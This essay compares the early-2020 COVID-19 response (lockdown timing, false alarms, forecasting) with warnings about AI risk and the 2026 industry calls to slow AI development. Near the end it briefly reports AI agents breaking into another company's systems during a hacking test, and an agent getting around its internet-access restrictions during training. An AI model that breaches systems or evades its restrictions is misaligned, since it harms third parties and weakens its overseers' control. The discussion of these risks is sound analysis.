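The statistician Simon Wood doubts the figure altogether. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the Imperial model to test how much its results depended on its assumptions. In the original, the rate at which people infect one another can change direction only on twelve chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements, including 16 and 23 March but none in between. If people had suddenly cut their contacts on 18 March, the model could only have shown a steady change between those dates.

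Wood and Wit replaced these straight lines with a flexible curve and corrected some of the delays between infection and hospital. In their version, each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other person some days before the lockdown, and new infections were already falling substantially. They conclude that the original model gives "no sound basis" for saying how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date.

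The death records are enough for a rough estimate of when infections peaked. British deaths had peaked by 10 April, according to a talk based on Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, and the delays they use imply that half of those who died did so within about 23 days of infection. Counting back 23 days suggests that infections had peaked by about 18 March, six days before the lockdown took effect. The full calculation also has to allow for people who died much sooner or later than that, which can shift the estimate by several days.

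A flexible curve tends to blur a sudden drop, which could make a fall on 24 March appear to begin earlier. Wood and Wit let the curve change more sharply at some times than others, and say they checked that this smoothing did not produce their result.

Even if they are right, waiting may still have done harm. They say their result does not mean that lockdowns had no effect. If infections began to fall before anyone had to stay at home, people had probably changed their behaviour at the government's request or on their own initiative, as Americans did on both sides of the Mississippi. Until then infections had been growing fast, so the same change a week earlier would have prevented many deaths. Wood's evidence is much stronger against the need for a legal order than against the value of acting early. It also makes it more important to know what people were waiting for, since it suggests that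 their own choices brought infections down.

Sweden, which relied mainly on voluntary measures, provides similar evidence. Imperial's modellers projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths under a policy like Sweden's, but Wood and colleagues put the actual number at about 6,000. A model will exaggerate the effect of government orders if it doesn't fully account for how much people protect themselves without them.

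### Countries that ordered earlier

David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, attacked the Inquiry's figure in UnHerd (2025) on the day the Inquiry published its report. He cited a study in *Health Economics* that did not find lower excess deaths in countries with earlier lockdown policies. He also cited a review of many studies, which estimated that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and called it "simply not credible" that one extra week could have cut deaths by almost half.

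The two percentages measure different things. The 3% is an average effect of lockdown orders, including orders that came when most people were already staying in. The 48% is the effect of moving the request and the order together, while infections were growing exponentially. Paton had some reason to compare them, though, because the Inquiry had described its figure in its summary as the effect of an order.

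In comparisons between countries, calendar dates are also a poor measure of how early a government acted. A country that locks down on 10 March with thousands of undetected infections is acting later in its own epidemic than one that locks down on 24 March with a few dozen. Governments with the worst outbreaks also have the most reason to lock down quickly, which can make early orders look useless or even harmful. Some governments copied their neighbours rather than responding to their own outbreaks, which weakens this objection somewhat.

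*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, an American study, found that the date of an order made only a modest difference overall, changing the time that cases and deaths took to peak by about one day. But they took much longer to peak in places that ordered late. The researchers suggest that an order may achieve little after a certain date. If so, an average over all places would hide the harm of ordering last.

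### Acting on a one-in-ten chance

The epidemic was certain by the middle of March but not in February, so whether the early movers were right depends on how people should respond to a disaster that will probably not happen.

Alexander makes the case for acting anyway in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. He notes that the best forecasters of American elections gave Donald Trump a 29% chance just before he won in 2016, and that Tetlock's superforecasters gave Brexit 23%. He thinks they did about as well as anyone could, and that the virus was no easier to predict. An April 2020 article in UnHerd supports him with a survey of 18 virologists and epidemiologists on 16 and 17 March. On average they expected 20,000 confirmed American cases by 29 March. There were 122,653, and only three of the experts had given a worst case that high.

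Alexander blames journalists for not asking how confident the experts were, rather than for failing to foresee the pandemic or even for repeating what experts told them. If the experts saw a 90% chance that nothing much would happen, he thinks the headline should have been a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. His example of good reporting is a 6 February article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play" and urged readers to buy essential supplies. Her advice was good, even though the first half of that sentence would be marked wrong if scored as a prediction.

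He traces the opposite habit to medicine, where doctors have learned from painful mistakes to distrust any treatment without good trials behind it. This habit causes problems when trials are impossible. According to a joke paper in the British Medical Journal, no trial had ever shown that parachutes prevent deaths, since half the subjects would have to jump without one. Alexander thinks the CDC reasoned this way about masks, telling people not to wear them because nobody had proved that they worked. He would have put the chance that they helped at about 80%.

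The 10% in the essay is Alexander's own illustration, written in April. If an official had honestly put the risk at one in a thousand in early February, his argument would show that her estimate needed a defence, but not that she was wrong to wait. He thinks that estimate would have been hard to defend, with Wuhan already under lockdown.

### A hundred dollars of beans

The thresholds for Falkovich's $100 of supplies are $1,000 at a 10% chance of an outbreak and about $3,300 at 3%, assuming the whole $100 is lost. If the household later eats $80 worth of the food, the precaution costs only $20, and the thresholds fall to $200 and about $670.

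Food shops stayed open, and a reader of Falkovich later asked whether the warning had been justified, given that supply chains were working. The supplies were still worth buying at that price, because nobody in February could be sure that shops would stay open, and having food at home meant fewer trips to crowded shops.

Fear of ridicule makes preparing harder to justify. Suppose a household would pay $500 to avoid looking foolish if no outbreak comes. If the chance of an outbreak is 10%, the household has a 90% chance of looking foolish, which adds an expected $450 to the $100 price of the supplies. The supplies must then save it at least $5,500 in an outbreak to be worth buying. If the chance is 3%, they must save at least $19,500. Fear of ridicule discourages precautions most when a danger is unlikely, because people who prepare for unlikely dangers look foolish more often.

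One commenter on Falkovich's essay wrote that basic preparation was obviously correct and that "it is also extremely likely you will look foolish in six months". A month later, another reader replied that the comment was now weird to read.

### Closing a city

Alexander thought that a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe would also have justified tough measures such as quarantine and social distancing. This does not follow from the calculation that justified buying beans, because those measures cost far more and nobody gets the money back if the danger passes.

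Whether a city of one million people should close for a month at a cost of £1 billion, or £1,000 a head, depends partly on the value placed on preventing a death. England's health service usually pays up to about £30,000 for an extra year of life. Wood and colleagues assume that each person who died of COVID-19 lost about ten years, which at that rate makes £300,000 per death. Britain's transport department uses a figure closer to £2 million when it assesses road safety schemes.

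| Value of preventing a death | Deaths the closure must prevent if an epidemic is certain | At a 10% chance | At a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | 3,300 | 33,000 | 111,000 |
| £2 million | 500 | 5,000 | 17,000 |

If the virus infected 40% of the city and killed 1% of those infected, 4,000 people would die. The 1% is Knock and colleagues' estimate for England at the start of the first wave. A 10% chance of an epidemic would not justify closing the city even at the higher value, because the closure would have to prevent more deaths than the virus could cause. Once an epidemic was certain, closing would be clearly justified at the higher value. At the lower value it would be barely justified, and only if it prevented most of the deaths.

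The city can also wait a week and look again. Waiting saves £1 billion if no epidemic is coming. If one is coming, Knock and colleagues' estimate for England implies that a week's delay causes about 410 extra deaths per million people, a loss of £820 million at the higher value of a life. At a 10% chance of an epidemic, waiting saves £900 million on average and loses £82 million. The average saving and loss are equal when the chance is about 55%.

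Waiting a week only works if the city learns something in that time. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that it is sometimes best to delay a measure while learning more about a disease, but that an epidemic as fast as COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to do so. A city with hardly any tests might know little more after a week, and it would then face four times as many infections. Tests cost little compared with a closure, so buying them in February made sense at almost any probability people were discussing.

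Wood and colleagues do a similar calculation for Britain's whole response. They assume it could have saved at most 300,000 lives, or three million years of life, and cautiously estimate that it cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output. That is about £330,000 per year of life, over ten times the health service's usual limit. They acknowledge that some of the damage would have occurred under any response.

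A country that was going to lock down anyway could have had a shorter lockdown by starting sooner, so the damage lockdowns do is not necessarily a reason to delay one. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person infected 0.68 others during the first lockdown, so infections fell by about a third with each round of transmission. At that rate, reversing one week of fourfold growth takes between three and four rounds, or roughly three to four weeks.

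### What false alarms cost

Alexander's rule sounds less convincing when the disaster doesn't happen, as with swine flu in 1976. That February, doctors found a new strain among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but there was no epidemic. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. The government stopped the programme in December, and the director of the CDC soon lost his job.

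Those officials did what Alexander recommends and acted on a small chance of a terrible outcome. Some scientists at the time proposed the less drastic option of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Making the vaccine was a modest precaution, like buying beans, but injecting 40 million healthy people was a drastic step, closer to closing the city.

The 2009 swine flu, a different strain, proved milder than feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for 65 million people and used only a small fraction. The CDC later estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide, so the warnings were wrong only about the scale. In February 2020, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Falkovich's essay recalled that the death rates reported in the first weeks of 2009 had been far too high, and expected the same of the coronavirus.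 Another predicted that most of the harm would come from overreaction. Both were reasoning sensibly from the most recent example they had.

Alexander admires the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for telling people in February 2020 that it was their civic duty to prepare. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing a CDC projection that there could be a million cases within months. There were about 30,000, nearly all in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. Alexander does not count her warning as a mistake. He argues that warnings like hers may have helped contain the outbreak, and that in any case she had said only that it might become a catastrophe.

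Both points are fair, but together they mean that a warner can never be proved wrong. If the disaster doesn't happen, she may have helped prevent it, or she may have said only that it could happen. We can judge people who warn of possibilities only if they say how likely each one is and someone counts all their warnings. People whose 10% warnings come true about one time in ten are judging the risk well. If someone gives fifty such warnings and none comes true, they are probably exaggerating.

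### Choosing the prescient afterwards

Few people kept such records before 2020, so most of the people credited with foresight that February were picked out later. Suppose 1,000 commentators know nothing about epidemics, and each raises the alarm over one new disease in ten, at random. About 100 of them will have warned about the coronavirus, and about ten of those will also have warned about the next serious outbreak and will seem good at prediction.

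The 2020 UnHerd article concedes that its praise for bloggers such as Falkovich and Alexander might be an example of this mistake. It doubts that this is the whole explanation, because its author had followed their arguments as they happened. The article ends with three predictions, each made with 65% confidence. One was that Britain would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by April 2021, but England alone had passed 66,000 by early December. Predictions made with 65% confidence should be wrong about a third of the time, so one miss is not surprising, but this one underestimated the virus in an article about how easily people do that.

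Falkovich did better than most here because he committed himself in advance. He wrote in his essay that he could have waited two months to see how large the American outbreak became, but preferred to submit his answer "for reality to grade". He also called the virus the best test of his community's reasoning since Bitcoin. That comparison is less impressive, because the community's members chose Bitcoin as a test after they knew the result.

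How early he was is also doubtful. For the later LessWrong review, the user DirectedEvolution went through the New York Times for February 2020.

| Dates | Articles on the virus | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 February | 85 | 12 |
| 8–15 February | 85 | 11 |
| 16–22 February | 65 | 9 |
| 23–27 February | 108 | 22 |

On 2 February the Times reported that the outbreak looked "increasingly like a pandemic". The reviewer thought only about two of that week's 85 articles really helped readers see what was coming, and that a reader could easily have missed them among the human-interest stories. By the last week, when Falkovich published, the warnings were hard to miss, and the reviewer concluded that he was responding to a danger that was already obvious. The reviewer thought his essay was valuable because it told a particular group of readers what they should be doing, while the Times was telling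 everyone what they could do.

The reviewer was more impressed by his share sale of 17 February, two days before the S&P 500 peaked. The index lost about a third of its value in five weeks, so selling 10% of his shares saved him roughly 3% of the value of his whole holding, provided he bought back near the bottom. A less friendly commenter later told him that he had got lucky once and should not try it again. One well-timed sale can't show whether he was lucky. The case for his supplies didn't depend on luck, because they would have been sensible to buy even if the virus had died out in March.

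### Should an institution fear a false alarm?

The UnHerd writer thinks people in government and the media keep quiet about 10% risks because they have bosses to please and reputations to protect, and nine times out of ten nothing will happen and they will look stupid. A warning that comes to nothing is mainly a personal embarrassment for a columnist, but a health agency has a better reason to worry, because its next warning will only work if people believe it.

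Suppose each false alarm loses a public health agency a tenth of its remaining audience. If the agency warns the public whenever the chance of disaster is 10%, it will raise about nine false alarms for every real one, and only 39% of the original audience will still be listening when the real one comes. If it waits until the chance is 50%, it will raise about one false alarm for every real one and keep 90% of its audience, but the chance may not reach 50% until the virus is widespread. The one-tenth figure is invented, though British memories of swine flu suggest that the true loss is above zero.

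Alexander's answer is to state the probability, since an agency that says "one in ten" has not been wrong when nothing happens. But his own example suggests that people may misread the number. When the forecaster Nate Silver gave Trump a 29% chance of winning, most people took it to mean that Trump would lose, and were shocked when he won. If an agency announces a 10% risk, some people may hear a promise of disaster and others that there is nothing to worry about.

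An agency that limits its public warnings is easier to defend if it is meanwhile buying tests and masks, which it can do without convincing the public of anything. But buying supplies can also bring ridicule. Roselyne Bachelot, France's health minister in 2009, was mocked for years for buying vaccine that went unused. Over the following decade, the state's stock of surgical masks fell from about a billion to little more than 100 million, and in early 2020 French hospitals ran short. Some French critics say the mockery made her successors afraid to overspend. Tight budgets and a decision to leave more of the buying to employers also contributed.

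## What does early 2020 tell us about warnings of danger from AI?

Sammy Martin, who cited Metaculus's 19% chance of a pandemic in a comment on Falkovich's essay, called the outbreak partly a test run for an existential risk, meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The virus was far less dangerous than that, but it showed people what it feels like to face a one-in-five chance of a global disaster within a year. He expected the same situation to return in the coming decades, and could imagine facing similar odds of a nuclear war, or of AI rapidly becoming dangerous, with a few months' notice.

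An anonymous reader replied that millions of deaths worldwide would be "kind of" meh, because lung disease from air pollution already kills that many people every year in countries like China and India. This reader discussed the forecast without embarrassment and did not dispute it, but did not think it described a major disaster.

Other people who worried about AI also treated the pandemic as a test of how the world responds to warnings, but they disagreed about the result.

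### Three advantages of a slow start

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a gloomy lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI develops from a useful tool into something that transforms the world. Krakovna uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by today's standards, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double.

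A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the world had all three advantages with the virus and that most of its institutions wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS, but the new virus could spread from people without symptoms, and some of the old lessons no longer applied. Western countries had ignored years of expert warnings about a coronavirus outbreak. They then had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the epidemic was in China, and most did neither. These precautions were cheap and everyone understood the danger, so she expected governments to do worse with AI, which is harder to picture.

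Krakovna's third point is close to Falkovich's. People were still calling the virus "overblown" in March, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement, and risked looking panicky when dismissing the danger looked prudent. She expected the same with AI, where people might go on dismissing each advance as not real AI until it was too late.

Her first point fits Britain and the United States better than Taiwan and South Korea, which had learned from their SARS and MERS outbreaks. In a comment written after the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna thought governments had generally responded faster to it than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions improve with practice, which smaller AI disasters might provide. But she also listed mistakes that governments had repeated. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did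 not want to cancel Christmas, and several countries banned travel to stop Omicron when it was already spreading at home.

One of her readers objected that AI would probably leave more time. Most institutions had taken about two months to act on the virus, which was too slow for an epidemic but would be fast enough if warning signs about AI lasted for years. The reader also pointed out that developers can decide not to build a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can decide whether a new virus appears.

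The second objection is stronger than the first. Governments had years to prepare for a pandemic before 2020, but France let its mask stock run down during that time. Krakovna thought this long neglect was a better guide to a slow AI takeoff than the rushed response of early 2020, which resembled a takeoff lasting months.

### Without a single alarm

Like Yudkowsky, Krakovna expected that no event would make it acceptable for everyone to worry about AI at once. In her 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Grace doubted that the lack of such an event mattered as much as he thought. She listed dangers that had led to real caution without any single alarm: climate change, the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, early gene-splicing experiments, and COVID-19. In these cases, evidence accumulated, discussion spread, and a few people warned of the problem early despite the embarrassment, which made it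 easier for others to follow. Grace thought shame probably slowed this process and that people should look for ways to reduce that shame.

A commenter asked how the pandemic had become so bad if she was right. One answer is that the process she describes did work in 2020, but it took about seven weeks from Zhong's announcement, and the virus spread too fast for that. Damage to the ozone layer built up slowly, so a wait of thirteen years was tolerable. Scientists published the first warning about the gases that destroy it in 1974, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987.

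Whether gradual persuasion is enough for AI therefore depends on how fast the danger grows. Grace thought this persuasion had already started, and pointed to surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at around 5%. But another commenter noted that a researcher can give that answer without thinking the risk is serious. As in the decision explanation, someone can write down 5%, conclude that extinction probably won't happen, and keep working as before.

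### The strong late reaction

By June 2020 Martin had become more hopeful about one part of his test. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, he agreed that governments had planned badly and moved slowly, but he thought that he and many others had underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was close. He recalled that in early March most of Europe had considered a full lockdown completely infeasible, and then one government after another imposed one.

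Martin collected predictions that had turned out too pessimistic. On 1 March a well-known LessWrong contributor had expected between 190 and 760 million people to die eventually. By the time Martin wrote, Good Judgment gave a 1% chance of more than 80 million deaths. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson had warned that governments should not expect much from copying a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later Germany and New Zealand had suppressed their first outbreaks by copying parts of that policy.

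Martin named this reaction "Morituri Nolumus Mori", a joke from one of Terry Pratchett's novels that means "we who are about to die don't want to". He thought it worked like a thermostat, with people staying at home when cases rose and going out again when they fell. That would explain why, for months, each infected American was infecting about one other person.

He said clearly that this would not be enough for every danger, and a rough calculation shows why. European lockdowns reduced the number of people each case infected to between 0.6 and 0.8. The Imperial researchers estimated in January 2020 that this number started at 2.6, so a fall to 0.7 would be a cut of 73%. If it had started at 2, the same cut would have left 0.54, and even a late lockdown would have ended the outbreak quickly. If it had started at 8, the cut would have left about 2.2, and the epidemic would have more than doubled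 with each round of infection even under lockdown.

Martin also imagined how a slow AI takeoff might follow the same course. Over a couple of years, some warning sign rises a little every day and a group of safety researchers raises the alarm, but hardly anyone listens. Smaller disasters happen and people fail to learn from them. Then attitudes change suddenly, and governments rush to restrict AI just before the crisis, or just too late. He thought this change could come without any new information. In February 2020, even worried experts had spoken softly to avoid causing panic, so each of them looked calmer than they were.

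Critics of this hopeful reading reply that countries had time to recover from a late response to the virus. Those that locked down late had more deaths, but their epidemics then shrank and the survivors could correct their mistakes. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get a second chance. One of Martin's readers asked how slow an AI takeoff would have to be for people to panic while panic could still help. Another thought that last-minute restrictions would work for only a few years, because researchers would find ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power.

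A third reader questioned whether the reaction would happen at all. Staying at home helped slow the epidemic, but it also protected the person who did it. People had mostly looked after themselves, a little later than the rationalists did. If the reader is right, we should not expect the same reaction to a danger that individuals cannot avoid by changing their own behaviour.

### "Late February 2020"

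Journalists and technology writers soon began comparing AI to the virus just before everyone noticed it. The blog post *The Difficulty of Living in Exponential Time* quotes an early example from March 2023, by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. He remembered weeks when lockdowns were clearly coming but "you sounded like a loon" if you told your family to stock up on toilet paper. He believed that AI had reached a similar point.

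The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was more tentative at first. In a talk at a forecasting conference, *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* (Patel, 2024), he asked whether everyone would suddenly realise that AI was the main thing happening in the world, as they had with the virus. He thought this was plausible, but also that AI might go the way of self-driving cars, which people hardly talked about once they arrived after years of excitement. An audience member compared the state of AI to January 2020, when it was time for officials to write plans but too early to ask anything of the public. This person said that in February everyone paying attention knew the virus was coming and looked at everyone else to see whether it was "okay to say it yet".

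About six months later, Patel had moved the date forward. The screenwriter John August (2025), writing in *Something's Coming* for friends who had not been following AI, quotes him as saying, "I think we're at what late February 2020 was for Covid, but for AI." August agreed that AI would soon become impossible to ignore, but warned that many supposed next big things had come to nothing and that the comparison "only goes so far".

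The best-known comparison between AI and early 2020 came in February 2026 from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. His essay "Something Big Is Happening" reached tens of millions of readers. In the shorter version published by Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020 and said AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. His evidence came mostly from his own job, where he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to finished work that was better than he would have done himself. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to experience the same within one to five years, or sooner.

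Shumer also gave a social reason for holding back earlier. He wrote that he had been giving friends and family a polite version because "the honest version sounds like I've lost my mind". Falkovich would predict this. But the essay's huge audience is hard to reconcile with a general ban on saying such things, and other people had by then been making the comparison for almost three years.

All these writers make February 2020 simpler than it was. The New York Times was running about a dozen articles a day on the virus early that month, and Coogan recalls in *AI Is Not Covid* that everyone in tech knew how fast a virus could spread. Yet Shumer remembers a few people talking about a virus overseas, and August remembers epidemiologists who knew what was coming before the news had reached most people. The experts were also less certain than August suggests, and the superforecasters thought a rapid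 rise in cases unlikely. The warnings were public, and people still disagreed about what they meant. This describes AI better than the usual comparison does, but it gives much less reason to assume that the people giving the warnings are right.

### What the critics object to

Nine days later, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, answered Shumer in Fortune with *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026). They agreed that AI could now do long and complex tasks at record speed, but disliked the alarm. They argued that AI gives power to anyone with a smartphone, and described a father who had used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness, find experts and get him the care that saved his life. They thought that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that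 frightened voters push legislators to restrict a technology that could help them.

This argument is about the comparison's effect on readers, so it could be correct even if Shumer's forecast is too. But Chilson and Frazier overlook how mild his advice was. They accuse him of telling people to become "preppers rather than creators", but he mainly told them to buy a $20-a-month subscription, spend an hour a day experimenting with AI and build the things they had always wanted to build. He also advised them to save money and be careful with new debt. These are small precautions, closer to Falkovich's beans than to a lockdown.

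Other critics attacked the comparison itself. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón called the virus fast, biological and indifferent to human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulations, purchasing departments and liability rules before it changes anything. This difference is real and gives people more chances to slow AI down. Pavón also wrote that Covid "didn't need a 5,000-word essay to convince you it was real", but some people apparently did need one in February 2020, since at least one reader of Falkovich's essay said it was the first thing that made them take the virus seriously.

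### Virus and AI on six points

The comparison is more useful broken into parts.

| | The virus, late February 2020 | AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured growth | Cases outside China, doubling in under four days | Length of tasks that models can complete, doubling in three to four months |
| Harm already visible | Wuhan, then Lombardy | Break-ins by AI agents, and perhaps fewer jobs for the young |
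| Agreed remedies | Testing, isolation and contact tracing, with disputes over masks and borders | None |
| Self-protection | Stocking up, staying in | Some for careers, none against losing control of AI |
| Expert agreement | Wide on the danger, poor on its size | Poor on both |
| Who gains from the alarm | Few people | AI companies, in some cases |

Patel said in 2024 that people call AI exponential, but that whether it is depends on what you put on the vertical axis. For the virus, it was the number of people infected. For AI, a fairly good candidate is now the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this measure. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, by the UK's AI Security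 Institute and others, are closer to four months.

AI capabilities double slowly compared with cases in an epidemic, which may explain why AI seems to have been stuck for so long at a stage like February 2020. In the three weeks before mid-March 2020, cases that doubled every four days would have doubled about five times. At METR's rate of about three months per doubling, five doublings take about 15 months. At four months per doubling, they take 20. Public concern does not necessarily grow as fast as either cases or AI capabilities.

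A more important difference is that doctors could roughly estimate what share of infections would end in death, whereas nobody knows how to convert the length of a coding task into harm. METR also said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which the leading models had reached. Britain had a similar problem in March 2020, when there were more infections than its laboratories could test for.

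**Visible harm.** Someone at Patel's talk suggested that ChatGPT had already been AI's March 2020. Patel disagreed because he thought the lockdown of Wuhan was a more serious sign for the virus than ChatGPT was for AI. He expected AI's equivalent to be an event that posed an immediate danger. An incident in July 2026 came closer. During a test of their hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It did real damage to another company, but was far less serious than the lockdown of a city.

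Shumer was mainly worried about jobs. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, called his comparison "fundamentally wrong" because it didn't match the economic data. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Reassuring figures are weak evidence of safety, as the quiet weeks outside China in February 2020 showed. But someone who dismisses every reassuring figure for that reason can never be proved wrong, so a forecast like Shumer's needs a date by which the job losses should appear.

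Even people who think AI is dangerous disagree about what to do about it. In early 2020, people argued about masks and travel bans, but few doubted that health workers should find infected people and isolate them. Patel tentatively compared pausing AI to China's zero-Covid policy, which in his view only delayed the virus, and compared research on keeping very capable AI under control to a vaccine. Several people in the audience preferred containment, which has worked against Ebola, and one wanted governments at least to be able to shut systems down in an emergency. Patel replied that no country gains an economic advantage by letting Ebola spread, while the first country to build AI that can do most human work might gain an enormous one.

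The great success of the American response, in his view, was Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop several vaccines in parallel. He credited it partly to economists who had worked out in 2004 how a government could promise to buy vaccines even if the disease faded away. One of Martin's readers argued more generally that in a crisis, leaders adopt whatever policies are already available from prestigious sources. If that is right, it is worth designing remedies for the dangers of AI even while nobody is paying attention to them.

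A month of food protects a household even if the neighbours have stored the same amount. Shumer's main advice about AI is valuable only to people who follow it before others do. He said himself that once everyone figures it out, "the advantage disappears". An AI subscription also doesn't protect anyone from an AI system that its makers cannot control.

This also makes the social explanation harder to test. In 2020 we could at least ask whether people who kept quiet in public were buying rice in private. People can do very little in private about the largest dangers from AI. They can speak up, change jobs or press for rules, but others can see them do all of these.

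Patel said that people's estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred, far more than estimates of Ebola's fatality rate, and he doubted that anyone could persuade officials in Beijing or the Gulf to stop on such a basis. Experts also disagree about when AI will be capable of most human tasks. August wrote that the average forecast had fallen from about 50 years away in 2020 to seven by the end of 2023, and that many people in the field were now saying three. Yet in June 2026 the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it in 2050, on a stricter definition and assuming that it comes this century. Virologists were badly wrong in March 2020 too, but they could see the error in the case counts within two weeks.

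A warning is most credible when the person giving it would lose by being believed. Some people who warn about AI have a financial interest in it, which gives listeners a respectable reason to discount what they say. Shumer runs an AI company, and his essay invites readers to follow him for advice on which model to pay for. August pointed out that Patel was building a media business around AI. This reason for doubt was mostly missing in 2020, when hardly anyone who warned about the virus stood to profit from it, apart from a few people who had bet against the market. But one member of Patel's audience suggested that companies also have a motive to avoid alarm, by releasing AI in steps too small to frighten anyone.

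### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to control the pace of the technology's development. They could lose money and standing if development slowed, so their warning is hard to dismiss as advertising. Signing together also gave each of them some of the protection that seven health officers had gained by coordinating on a conference call.

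On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. ANI also reported that Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, posted "Dario is right".

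After this, it is hard to argue that people in the industry lack permission to say that AI is moving too fast. The heads of competing companies had said so publicly and agreed with one another. Some ridicule remains, such as Chilson and Frazier's comparison of Shumer to Chicken Little, but an engineer who raises the subject at lunch in autumn 2026 is repeating her chief executive's view.

Government officials may be in a different position. President Trump rejected the calls, and said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A federal official who disagrees has good reason to consider what happened to Messonnier in 2020 before saying so.

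Competition seems to be the main obstacle to AI companies acting on warnings. The news site Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This reason to continue is unrelated to embarrassment, and a company can have it while fully believing in the danger.

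Social permission can solve only some problems of this kind. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to slow down. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them. The last two rows are alternatives.

| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The firm slows | 3 | 0 |
| The firm continues, and values a lead more than it fears the danger | 4 | 1 |
| The firm continues, and fears the danger more than it values a lead | 2 | 1 |

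A firm in the last row will slow down if it believes its rival will, because 3 is better than 2. Two such firms are in the same position as the Bay Area health officers, and a promise they both trust is enough to get them to slow down. A firm in the middle row does better by continuing, whether or not its rival slows down. Two of these firms will both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Reassurance can't change this, so they need someone who can check what each is doing and punish a firm that breaks an agreement to slow down.

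For the most part, only governments can do that. Competition law may even stop companies from agreeing with each other to hold back products. So part of what Amodei asked for depends on legal authority, as Chu's tests did in Seattle. The president has so far refused to use his authority.

Companies do stop on their own when the problem is internal. OpenAI halted most work on its most capable models in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training once it was confident in new safeguards. Similarly, the basketball league suspended its season when one of its players tested positive for COVID-19. OpenAI's halt gives little evidence about whether a company would stop because of a danger it shares with everyone else.

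Many people also disagree with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over its own safety concerns, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Chilson and Frazier think that fear of AI is itself the danger. These people are not privately alarmed, so a signal from their peers would not lead them to voice alarm. To change their minds, they would need better evidence, or an argument that a small chance of disaster is worth making sacrifices to avoid.

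If the companies had been waiting only for permission, they should have moved quickly after 12 September, as the exhibitors in Barcelona did within days of Ericsson's withdrawal. On 29 September, six of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Its reported terms covered internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but did not limit how fast anyone could build AI.
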